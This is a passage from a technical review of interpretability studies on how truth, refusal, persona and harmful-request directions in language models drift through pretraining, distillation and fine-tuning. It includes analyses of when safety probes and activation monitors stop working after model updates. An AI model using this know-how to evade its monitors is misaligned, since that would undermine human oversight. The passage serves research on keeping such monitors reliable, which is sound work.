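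Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the cosine of 0.58 for medical advice with 0.97 for personas, but these come from different layers. At layer 56 the persona figure is 0.82, so the gap is smaller than it appears, though still large. Each persona model was also trained on only 300 examples, while the misaligned Llama model was trained on about 7,000. Sturgeon and colleagues did train a character model on equally many examples, and its judgements of falsehoods shifted less than the misaligned model's did, but they do not report its cosine, so part of the rotation may still come from more training.

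The original direction remained partly useful even after a large rotation. It still detected that the misaligned Llama model had come to treat denials of historical atrocities as closer to true. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is that of true ones, the denials rose by 0.48 according to the original probe and by 0.29 according to the misaligned model's own probe.

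Transfer can also fail when training targets beliefs. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned post-trained models on synthetic company memos, news articles and other documents describing an invented situation. They then used truth probes from the unmodified models to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. In Qwen3-14B the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, while in Llama-3.3-70B it fell only to 0.82.

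The fall in Qwen may reflect a change in what the model represents as true rather than a shift in the truth direction. The documents also made Qwen rate fictional things they never mentioned as more likely to be real, raising the chance it gave Harry Potter from 1 to 55 percent. If the model represents fiction as fact, a probe that reads this representation correctly will sort the statements less well. Comparing the old probe with a fresh one, as Tsatsos does, would help distinguish this from drift. In Llama, the gap between the chances the model gave to real and made-up things also shrank, from 78 to 23 points, but the old probe worked nearly as well as before. An old truth probe can therefore keep working even when the model's answers have changed a good deal.

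### Why refusal might change more than truth

One possible explanation is that the base model's "refusal" direction mostly reflects the subject of the request rather than refusal. The direction is the model's average activations on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, but a base model refuses only some harmful requests. In a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, the same subtraction also includes the difference between refusing and answering. Truth labels are correct for every model because they depend on the statement, not on how the model responds.

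This alone can produce a low cosine. Suppose every version of a model has the same two perpendicular axes, one for harmful subjects and one for refusing. In a base model that never refuses, the two sets of requests differ by 3 units along the first axis only, which gives (3, 0). In the assistant, they also differ by 10 units along the second, which gives (3, 10). The cosine between these two differences is 0.29, an angle of 73 degrees, although neither axis has moved.

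The choice of examples does change the refusal direction this much in practice. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared two kinds of refusal direction within a single model, one built from refused harmful requests and the other from refused harmless requests. Both used harmless requests that the model answered as the baseline. The mean cosine between the two kinds was only about 0.10. The very low cosine between base and post-trained models is therefore weak evidence that a refusal direction rotated. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had sorted the base model's prompts by whether it refused them.

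This objection doesn't apply to Du, Fan and colleagues, whose models already refused harmful requests at the start. Their method could still mix subject matter with refusal, and the mixture could change as the model refuses less. But the direction they followed initially worked for refusal, so the drift they found is the better evidence that a broad direction can move.

Another explanation is that refusal forms late. Pretraining text contains many true and false statements but few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so the base model may have no mature refusal direction to preserve. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) fits this explanation. In the OLMo series of open models, the base model showed little refusal, but the refusal directions from the supervised stage onwards stayed closely aligned with the final model's.

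The OLMo result also suggests that directions that form late aren't always fragile, since a direction that appeared only in post-training lasted through several more stages of it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence about whether directions keep their effect on behavior. In three models trained to refuse through several directions, four to six of the directions from different stages of training could still reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 80 percent in the final model. Only two to four could reduce it to below half, so the effect often survived but not always at full strength. Late formation can explain why the base direction fails in the assistant, but not why an established refusal direction drifts under instruction tuning. Persona directions, which form early, offer a separate test of whether early formation helps.

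The remaining explanation is that post-training acts on refusal directly. Developers train assistants to refuse some requests and answer others, but few of their training examples involve classifying statements as true or false. This would explain why the base model differs from the two assistants, and why the supervised model's direction closely matches Instruct's, since developers trained the same behaviour into both.

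The ten-epoch experiment shows that training can disturb refusal even when the data contain nothing meant to weaken it. The reasoning problems and general dialogue reward the model for answering thousands of requests in a row, which may work against refusing. The researchers found less drift when they combined the penalty with about 1,000 safety-related examples, around 6 percent of the data. OLMo's later training stages may have preserved refusal because they continued to train it, though the published checkpoints differ in too many ways to confirm this.

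The truth direction also changes when the training involves truthfulness. Training Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, which presents false or misleading claims as correct, rotated the direction much further than training on 300 in-character answers did. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.58 after the medical advice and 0.82 after the in-character answers. The direction covered the same range of subjects before both kinds of training, so its breadth cannot explain the difference.

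## Persona directions followed from early pretraining to the finished assistant

Usable persona directions exist almost from the start of pretraining, so they should change little during fine-tuning if early formation makes a direction stable. A persona direction represents a character trait, such as cruelty or a habit of flattery. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies of its weights from throughout training. The checkpoints run from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and ten come from the first 130 billion.

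### Getting a persona out of a base model

An assistant can be told to act evil, but a base model only continues text, so the researchers wrote passages about a character called Alex. One passage described him as wanting to cause suffering, and its counterpart described him as devoted to human wellbeing. After each passage, the model continued an unfinished sentence, such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, for up to 64 tokens. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations gave 100 continuations for each persona. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of continuation, at layer 16 for three of the traits and layer 20 for humour.

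Without this filter, a checkpoint that ignored the descriptions would produce two sets of similar text, and the difference between them would be mostly noise. But the filter also means that the method can't produce a vector until the model can write well enough to pass it. The first usable vectors came from the checkpoint at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22 percent of pretraining, so the directions had formed by then and may well have formed earlier.

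The early vectors had specific effects. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from the same continuations with shuffled labels barely changed the trait scores. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls at the five checkpoints tested.

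### A long way in small steps

The cosine with the final vectors, about 0.3 for the earliest ones, rose steadily as training went on. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were always similar. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the direction persists, but high similarity between neighbours is compatible with a very large total drift. From the third checkpoint to the last there are 14 steps. If each step turned the vector in a new direction, with a cosine of 0.92 between neighbours, the cosine between the first and last vectors would be

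$$0.92^{14} \approx 0.31$$

The slowing of the vectors' movement is better evidence of stability. The interval from 13 to 21 billion tokens covers 8 billion tokens, and the interval from 3.0 to 5.9 trillion covers about 360 times as many, yet the vectors moved most in the early intervals. However, training usually makes smaller updates towards the end, which would slow every direction. Tracking unrelated directions through the same checkpoints would show whether persona vectors settle sooner than others.

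Some of the drift may also come from changes in the content of the continuations each checkpoint wrote. Harm done for pleasure became more common in the evil continuations early in training, while avoidance of direct disagreement declined throughout training in the sycophantic ones. A difference of means computed from more sadistic text will point in a different direction even if no axis inside the model has moved. The base model's "refusal" direction has the same problem. Running one fixed set of texts through all 17 checkpoints would separate the effect of changing text from changes inside the model.

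### Transfer to the finished assistant

The researchers added the vectors to the final base model and to the models from three successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens of pretraining still raised trait scores in the finished assistant, and later vectors generally raised them more.

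Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impolite vector and strengthened the effect of the other three. The weakening fits the polite tone of the example answers. DPO, which trains on preferences against harmful content, weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors. Reinforcement learning had little further effect.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise after supervised fine-tuning to vectors being easier to extract from models that follow instructions. That could explain the rise where they extracted a new vector from the fine-tuned model, but it can't explain the rise in the transfer test, where the vector came from the base model. Perhaps the fine-tuned model responds more strongly to the same vector.

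As with refusal, a weaker effect after DPO could mean that the threshold for the behaviour rose rather than that the direction rotated. The published cosines compare pretraining checkpoints with each other, so the drift during post-training is unknown for persona directions, though it is known for truthfulness.

The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Vectors already worked when taken from its earliest public checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of pretraining. They drifted less than in OLMo, as expected given the much later first measurement. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept their effect on the finished assistant, but vectors for evil had almost no effect on it if they came from before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens.

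This exception matters because evil was the easiest of the four traits to steer. The push was weaker for evil than for the others, at 0.3 times the typical length of an activation, compared with 0.5 for sycophantic and 0.7 for impolite. But evil vectors from the end of pretraining seem to have worked at that strength. The early ones had therefore lost some of their effect, so forming early did not guarantee that a direction would transfer.

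### How a vector at a cosine of 0.3 can still steer

Let $\hat d_0$ be an early vector and $\hat d_1$ the final one, both of length 1. At a cosine of 0.3, the early vector splits into

$$\hat d_0 = 0.3\,\hat d_1 + 0.95\,u$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $\hat d_1$. On OLMo's base checkpoints, the researchers added vectors of half the typical activation length for every trait but humour. Such a push moves the activation by 0.15 of that length along the final direction and by 0.48 along the remainder, $u$.

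The remainder therefore must not wreck the text, even though it is nearly half as long as the activation it is added to. It also must not lower the trait by as much as the other part raises it.

Suppose first that the remainder has no effect. Then the early vector is equivalent to the final vector at 30 percent of the strength. This is possible, since the researchers used a strength of 0.15 for the impolite vector in Apertus. It would also explain why the evil vectors failed there, if the part along the final direction had become too short to have an effect. An easy test is to steer with the final vector at 0.15 and see whether the scores match those of the early vector at 0.5.

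But the remainder may itself carry the trait. The final vector is an estimate, and it too contains things that have nothing to do with the trait, such as a typical tone or subject. Suppose activations had three entries and only the first one made the model evil:

| Vector | Entries | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Final | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.60 |
| Early | (0.50, 0, 0.87) | 0.50 |
| Part of the early vector along the final one | (0.18, 0.24, 0) | 0.18 |
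| Remainder | (0.32, −0.24, 0.87) | 0.32 |

The cosine between the early and final vectors is 0.3, yet the early vector has 83 percent of the final one's effect, and most of that effect comes from the part of the early vector that is orthogonal to the final one. In this example, the direction that produces the effect has not moved, and only components that don't contribute to the effect have changed.

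A comparison within the final OLMo base model suggests that this happens in practice. Besides the descriptions of Alex, the researchers extracted evil vectors from short dialogues and from stories. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5, although they came from one model with no training in between. The researchers then tested each vector on all three kinds of text. These are the increases in the evil score:

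| Vector extracted from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The story vector raised the score on dialogues by 25.5, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. If only the part along the dialogue vector mattered, and effects grew in proportion to length, the story vector would have raised the score by less than half as much as the dialogue vector did. Scores varied widely between answers, so the story vector's lead may be chance, but a gain of only 9 would have been hard to miss. The parts in which the vectors differ evidently help with steering, or at least the shared part isn't all that matters.

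Changing the type of text in a single model already brings the cosine below 0.5, so a cosine of 0.3 between an early and a final vector is weaker evidence of change than it looks. Changing the judge that filters the continuations made much less difference, with vectors for the same trait having cosines of at least 0.93 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini.

A direct test would steer with the remainder alone. *Many Are My Names*, a 2026 study of assistant personas, offers a refinement. Adding any direction moves activations along an axis if its cosine with the axis is high enough, so the study adds many random directions from a learned dictionary, fits a line that predicts the movement at later layers from the cosine, and counts only movement beyond that line as the tested direction's own contribution. Applied to early persona vectors, this method would show how much of their effect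 the cosine of 0.3 can account for.

### Why evil comes before humour

The four traits did not all emerge at the same time. In OLMo, evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Extraction first worked at roughly that 12-billion-token point, so the evil direction was already at full strength when it could first be measured.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that more common and simpler traits appear earlier. They say evil is shallow and widespread online, while humour needs a skill with language that the base model was still acquiring. This is a conjecture, because they did not count examples of either trait in the training data.

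In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared how models represent facts with how often those facts' subjects and answers appear together in the pretraining data. They studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the activation for the subject to the activation for the answer, then measured how often an edit based on the map changed the model's answer as intended. In OLMo-7B, the edits worked almost perfectly once subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether the model reached that number early or late in training. The correlation between these co-occurrence counts and the success of the edits was 0.82.

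These relations are narrow, as each concerns one kind of fact. The map for largest cities was among the best and the map from stars to constellations among the worst, though neither relation is clearly broader than the other. So a narrow representation can form early if its subject is common enough. This result doesn't automatically apply to traits, because a relation needs a whole map rather than the single direction a trait needs, and the frequency of a trait such as cruelty can't be measured by counting pairs of words.

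Breadth explains the order of the four traits poorly. Humour lagged far behind evil, although it covers about as many subjects. The humour prompts included questions about how computers and refrigerators work.

Simplicity remains a plausible explanation, although the humour results aren't fully comparable with the others. The researchers steered with the humour vector at 0.3 times the typical activation length and the other three at 0.5, choosing strengths that kept the text coherent. Human raters also agreed with the judge less often on humour (86 to 87 percent of comparisons) than on evil (93 to 97 percent). Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo, even though Apertus rarely wrote anything funny when prompted until late in training. The late, weak humour direction may therefore be partly due to OLMo and the settings used on it.

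### A component shared by many roles

Four traits are a small sample, and they may overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.75 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable" in one model, and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". In OLMo, the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel through pretraining. If many traits share a component, it is broader than any one trait and could be the part that persists through training.

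Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a component in three finished assistants: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five instructions per role and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They used a judge model to discard answers that did not fit the role, and took the mean activation over the rest as the role vector. They then subtracted the average of all role vectors from each one and found the principal components of the results.

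The main component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of the roles along it was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' normal way of answering fell close to one end, so Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis directly:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

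Here $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the mean activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar h_r$ is the vector for role $r$, computed only from answers that stayed fully in the role. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between the axis and the main component was above 0.71.

Much of the Assistant Axis existed before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from finished assistants and added it to base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions then described therapists, consultants and other helpful people more often, and spiritual or religious callings less often. Here a vector from a later model affected an earlier one, the reverse of the OLMo experiment. Post-training seems to have taken over an existing direction for helpful humans and added further associations to it, such as being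 an AI.

They also ran the Gemma assistant's role-play answers through the base model and repeated the analysis. The base model's three main components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the assistant's. Both models processed the same texts, so these cosines are not affected by changing examples, as the OLMo cosines are. The comparison tests how the base model represents role-play text, not whether it can role-play.

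Lu and colleagues also found cosines above 0.99 between base and assistant vectors for the same role, but this is weak evidence that the role-specific parts of the vectors match. Each role vector is an average of activations, so it includes whatever the activations share across roles, and a large shared part can keep the cosine high. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, although the parts that distinguish them are perpendicular. The principal components avoid this problem because the analysis subtracts the common average first.

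The fall from 0.93 to 0.83 suggests that broad directions may be more stable, since the component that accounts for the most variation among roles changed least. But the evidence is only three cosines from one pair of models. Smaller components are also harder to estimate reliably, because two components of similar size can mix when the data change slightly, which would lower their cosines without any real drift.

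Lu and colleagues found a similar main component when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits. It ran from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), Zhong and Li report that the main component across 88 traits had a cosine of about 0.52 with an assistant direction, while the direction for a single trait, compliance, had only 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the difference to averaging over many traits. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the main component, because they computed the assistant direction from answers in the same 88 traits.

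The meaning of the shared component may depend on the list of traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes 385 trait directions. Their main component explains 37 percent of the variance and separates precise, knowledgeable characters from vague, superficial ones. The second component, interpersonal warmth, explains 22 percent. The main component is close to an assistant's manner but not identical to it, and a list with more villains or ghosts might have produced a different one.

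Nobody has yet tracked a component shared by the trait vectors through the OLMo checkpoints, so we don't know whether it forms before the separate traits or outlasts them. Removing it from the early and final evil vectors would show whether what remains still steers the model. One could also add the early impolite vector to the finished assistant and score its answers for evil. If the scores rose as much as with the early evil vector, the part of the evil vector that survived training would be something like general nastiness.

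These researchers also did not follow a matched set of narrow directions. Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour all apply to almost any subject, and so does the Assistant Axis. A matched narrow set might include an Alex who is cruel only to colleagues, or one who lies only about medicine, extracted at the same checkpoints from the same number of continuations. Such characters are probably rarer in web text than plain villains, so if a narrow vector appeared late or transferred badly, the cause could be the trait's rarity rather than its narrowness. Separating the two would require narrow traits that are common, or broad ones that are rare.

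## A direction for harmful requests compared with 38 control directions

The OLMo persona study tracked four broad traits but no unrelated directions that could show how much drift is normal. Tsatsos made that comparison for the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes kept working. In the distilled models, directions built from labels unrelated to harm rotated about as far.

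### Two successors for each base model

The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each had two fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek made a reasoning model by distillation, which means training the base model on text written by a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The base model's own developer made a chat model by instruction tuning.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts. The safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, as a question about how to kill a computer process would. The prompts fall into eight groups, such as historical events and privacy. Each probe was a logistic regression on activations averaged over a prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until he had tested on every group. For a second test, he trained on all of XSTest and applied the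 probe to OR-Bench, a set by other researchers from which he took 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The AUC measures how well the probe ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones.

The rotation is the drift of the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts. Except for the last column, these figures are for XSTest:

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC of base probe on base model | AUC of base probe on successor | AUC of successor's own probe | Change in AUC on OR-Bench |
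|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
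| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

Applying the base model's probe to a successor changed its AUC by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The angle between the base and successor directions predicted this change poorly. The direction rotated by more than 30 degrees in all four distilled models, where XSTest AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. In the two models with the smallest rotations, it rose by 0.006 and 0.027.

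Some of this stability comes from the choice of comparison. The successors separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts slightly better than the base models do, which can hide a loss from reusing the base model's probe. Compared with a probe trained on the successor itself, the base probe did slightly worse on XSTest in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

The XSTest intervals are also too narrow, because any two of the eight test rounds share six of their seven training groups. Even without widening, the interval for the distilled Math model includes losses of up to 0.045. The agreement across families and on OR-Bench is better evidence than any single interval.

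### The share of the separation that a rotated probe should keep

To work out what a rotation should cost, Tsatsos converts each AUC into a class separation $d'$, the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread,

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

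where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled Llama model, the successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, so $d'$ is 2.09. The base probe has an AUC of 0.897 and a $d'$ of 1.79, or 86 percent of the available separation. Tsatsos's average of the shares from the eight test rounds is 88 percent.

Suppose the two classes are equally spread in every direction. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the line between their centres then measures only $\cos\theta$ times the distance between them, while the spread it measures stays the same. The separation is therefore multiplied by $\cos\theta$, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. Even this 18 percent reduction, from 2.09 to 1.71, would lower the AUC only from 0.930 to 0.887.

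| Base model | Distilled: cos θ | Distilled: share kept | Chat: cos θ | Chat: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In all four distilled models, the probe kept more than the rotation predicts. This is weak evidence, since only the Math model's interval excludes a difference of zero, and the p-value of 0.035 across families is calculated from only four numbers. In the chat models, the difference is positive in some and negative in others.

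By the same conversion, the base probes kept 91 to 99 percent of the separation that the distilled models' own probes found on OR-Bench. In two chat models they kept only 74 percent (Llama) and 77 percent (Qwen2.5-14B), although the direction had rotated by only 24 and 17 degrees. So a small angle doesn't guarantee that a probe transfers well to new prompts.

### How a direction can rotate without spoiling the probe

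Real activations are not round clouds. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the separation for a probe with weights $w$ when the spread differs by direction:

$$d'(w) = \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ is the average covariance within the classes. Suppose $\delta$ is (2, 0), and prompts within each class have a spread of 1 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) has a separation of 2. A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) points 37 degrees away from the first probe but still has a separation of 1.999. Its weight on the second axis multiplies a number that is nearly the same for every prompt, so it adds almost the same amount to every score. If the spread were 1 along both axes, the second probe's separation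 would fall to 1.6.

This can explain why two good probes can have such different weights. The cosines between the base probes and the distilled models' own probes were only 0.67 to 0.77, which correspond to angles of 39 to 48 degrees. Tsatsos did not measure the angle between two probes trained on the same model, so part of this gap may not come from distillation. In one group of datasets that Ying and colleagues tested, the ordinary cosine between probes explained only 6 percent of the variation in transfer AUC. A cosine that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it explained at least 93 percent in every group.

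The 17 to 35 degrees needs a slightly different explanation, because it is the angle between differences of means. If the classes come to differ along a new axis, the prompts do vary along that axis. But the old probe ignores it. Suppose the difference between the classes changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.3), a rotation of 33 degrees. The probe (1, 0) still measures a separation of 2 and has an AUC of 0.92, as before. A new probe could use the second axis too, and how much it would gain depends on the spread there:

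| Spread along the new axis | Separation for the best new probe | Share kept by the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.28 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.98 |

The middle row is the round-cloud case, where the share equals cos 33°. The distilled models look more like the last row, where the new difference lies along an axis on which prompts of the same class already vary a lot. Alternatively, a new probe trained on 450 prompts may be unable to make full use of the new axis.

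*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that a set of probes can't detect. For a single probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. Most of the ways a model can change therefore don't affect a given probe, whether the probe is for a broad concept or a narrow one.

### Wording, thresholds and steering

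The probes partly detect wording that sounds harmful. A classifier given only the prompt text reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the base probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default thresholds, the base probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench requests that only sound harmful. Both models receive the same text, so a probe that relies on wording may transfer well even if the model's representation of harm has changed.

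The old thresholds held up less well than the AUCs. At those thresholds, the probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of these harmless requests in the distilled models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then updated the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while no AUC in the set changed by more than 0.0058. If the spread of the scores stayed the same, that rise corresponds to the harmless prompts' scores moving about 1.3 standard deviations towards the threshold.

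Tsatsos did not test whether the direction still affects behaviour. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a probe direction for cognitive biases such as neglecting base rates. Changing the steering strength moved the rate of biased answers steadily between 31 and 69 percent. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama model of the same size, the rate only fluctuated within 5 points, even though a probe could still detect the bias distinction. A direction may therefore stop affecting behaviour even when a probe can still read it. However, the steering may have been too weak for the distilled model, because Liu and Sreedhar did not calibrate its strength there.

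### What the 38 controls measured

To find out whether 30 to 35 degrees is a large rotation for a direction under distillation, Tsatsos sorted the same 450 prompts by 38 labels unrelated to safety and computed a difference of means for each label. Thirty-five labels came from every possible division of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three were whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median. None of the labels correlated above 0.23 with the safety label.

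In three of the four families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group splits, and in the Math family it rotated slightly less than all of them. The margins were about 0.01 in cosine, or roughly one degree. Correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines by up to 0.03, so the order of directions this close together means little. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

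These labels differ in breadth, though Tsatsos did not choose them for that purpose. A group split mixes several unrelated kinds of prompt, so it doesn't represent a single concept. The other three labels can apply to a text on any subject. Length has the widest coverage, since every text has a length, and a model presumably learns to represent it early. Yet the length direction rotated more than the safety direction. This goes against the explanations that wide coverage or early formation limits rotation, though it is only one label on one set of short prompts.

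The controls are also less varied than one might expect from 38 directions. Each of the 35 split directions is a combination of the same eight group averages, so together they span at most seven dimensions, and their close agreement is unsurprising. The safety direction also rotated by almost the same amount, which is more informative because this direction separates prompts within the groups.

This pattern would arise if distillation added to every difference between activations a perpendicular change about 65 percent as long as the difference itself. Every direction would then turn by about 33 degrees, whatever it represents, and the angle would measure how much the model had changed. An earlier, less fully documented run by Tsatsos fits this explanation. In that run, models that had received only reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to the base models', and the safety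 direction kept a cosine of at least 0.999.

The broad, meaningful direction for harmful requests rotated about as much under distillation as control directions built from arbitrary groupings of prompts. This weakens the claim that general directions drift less than others. Low drift in a broad direction is therefore weak evidence that breadth makes it stable, unless unrelated directions in the same model drift more. The truth probes, for instance, may have kept a cosine of 0.97 after persona fine-tuning because 300 examples changed the model very little.

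None of the 38 control labels is a narrow version of the safety label, such as "harmful, but only about privacy", so the comparison can't show whether the direction for such a label would rotate more. Tsatsos also reports the controls only for distillation, not for the chat models, so they don't cover ordinary instruction tuning.

### A narrow probe that failed more often

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of broad directions, although many of its probes failed. Duan trained probes on two assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then added rank-16 LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, safety behaviour or the removal of personal data from text. The AUC of the unchanged probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of the tests with these adapters. Storing the weights at lower precision without further training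 caused a drop this large in only 2 percent of tests, which suggests that Tsatsos's use of 4-bit precision for the largest models made little difference.

Four kinds of probe went through the same updates. The last column applies Tsatsos's conversion to Duan's median AUCs, so it is approximate:

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Tests with a fall of 0.05 or more | Share of separation kept |
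|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0.92 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 0.88 |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 0.88 |
| Personal data in a text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 0.69 |

Duan suggests that the personal-data probe is fragile because its label is narrow. The probe detects specific private details in otherwise matched texts. Such a feature may lie along a low-variance direction that fine-tuning displaces more easily than the direction for a broad feature like harmfulness.

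Part of the sevenfold difference in failure rates comes from the starting AUCs, because the lower a probe's starting AUC, the higher its failure rate. Losing 20 percent of the separation lowers an AUC of 0.993 by 0.018 but an AUC of 0.848 by 0.053, which is enough to count as a failure. In terms of separation, the first three probes are nearly equal, but the personal-data probe still differs clearly from them.

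Duan also points out that some of the fine-tuning directly retrained how the models handle personal data. That can't be the whole reason, since in a smaller test the personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under all three updates tried, including safety training. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the loss across a sample of tests, so in most cases the information was still there but the direction for reading it had changed.

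It is also hard to separate the effect of a feature being narrow from the effect of it being a surface feature of the text. Whether a text contains a private detail is both. Prompt length is a broad surface feature, and its direction also rotated more than the safety direction. Directions for surface features might therefore move most, whether the features are narrow or broad. The XSTest probes are evidence against this, because they respond partly to alarming words and were the most stable of Duan's four.

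## Which dictionary features survive fine-tuning

Duan's probes covered only four labels, too few to show whether narrow features shift more than broad ones. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions in a model without needing labels, so researchers can check which ones survive fine-tuning. However, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model also find partly different directions, so researchers have to separate these differences from the effect of fine-tuning.

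### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. The list is a dictionary, and each entry is a feature. In the common TopK version, an activation $h$ passes through two steps:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step gives every feature a strength and sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. The second step multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each feature therefore has both a direction and a firing pattern, which is the set of texts on which its strength is above zero, and either can change without the other.

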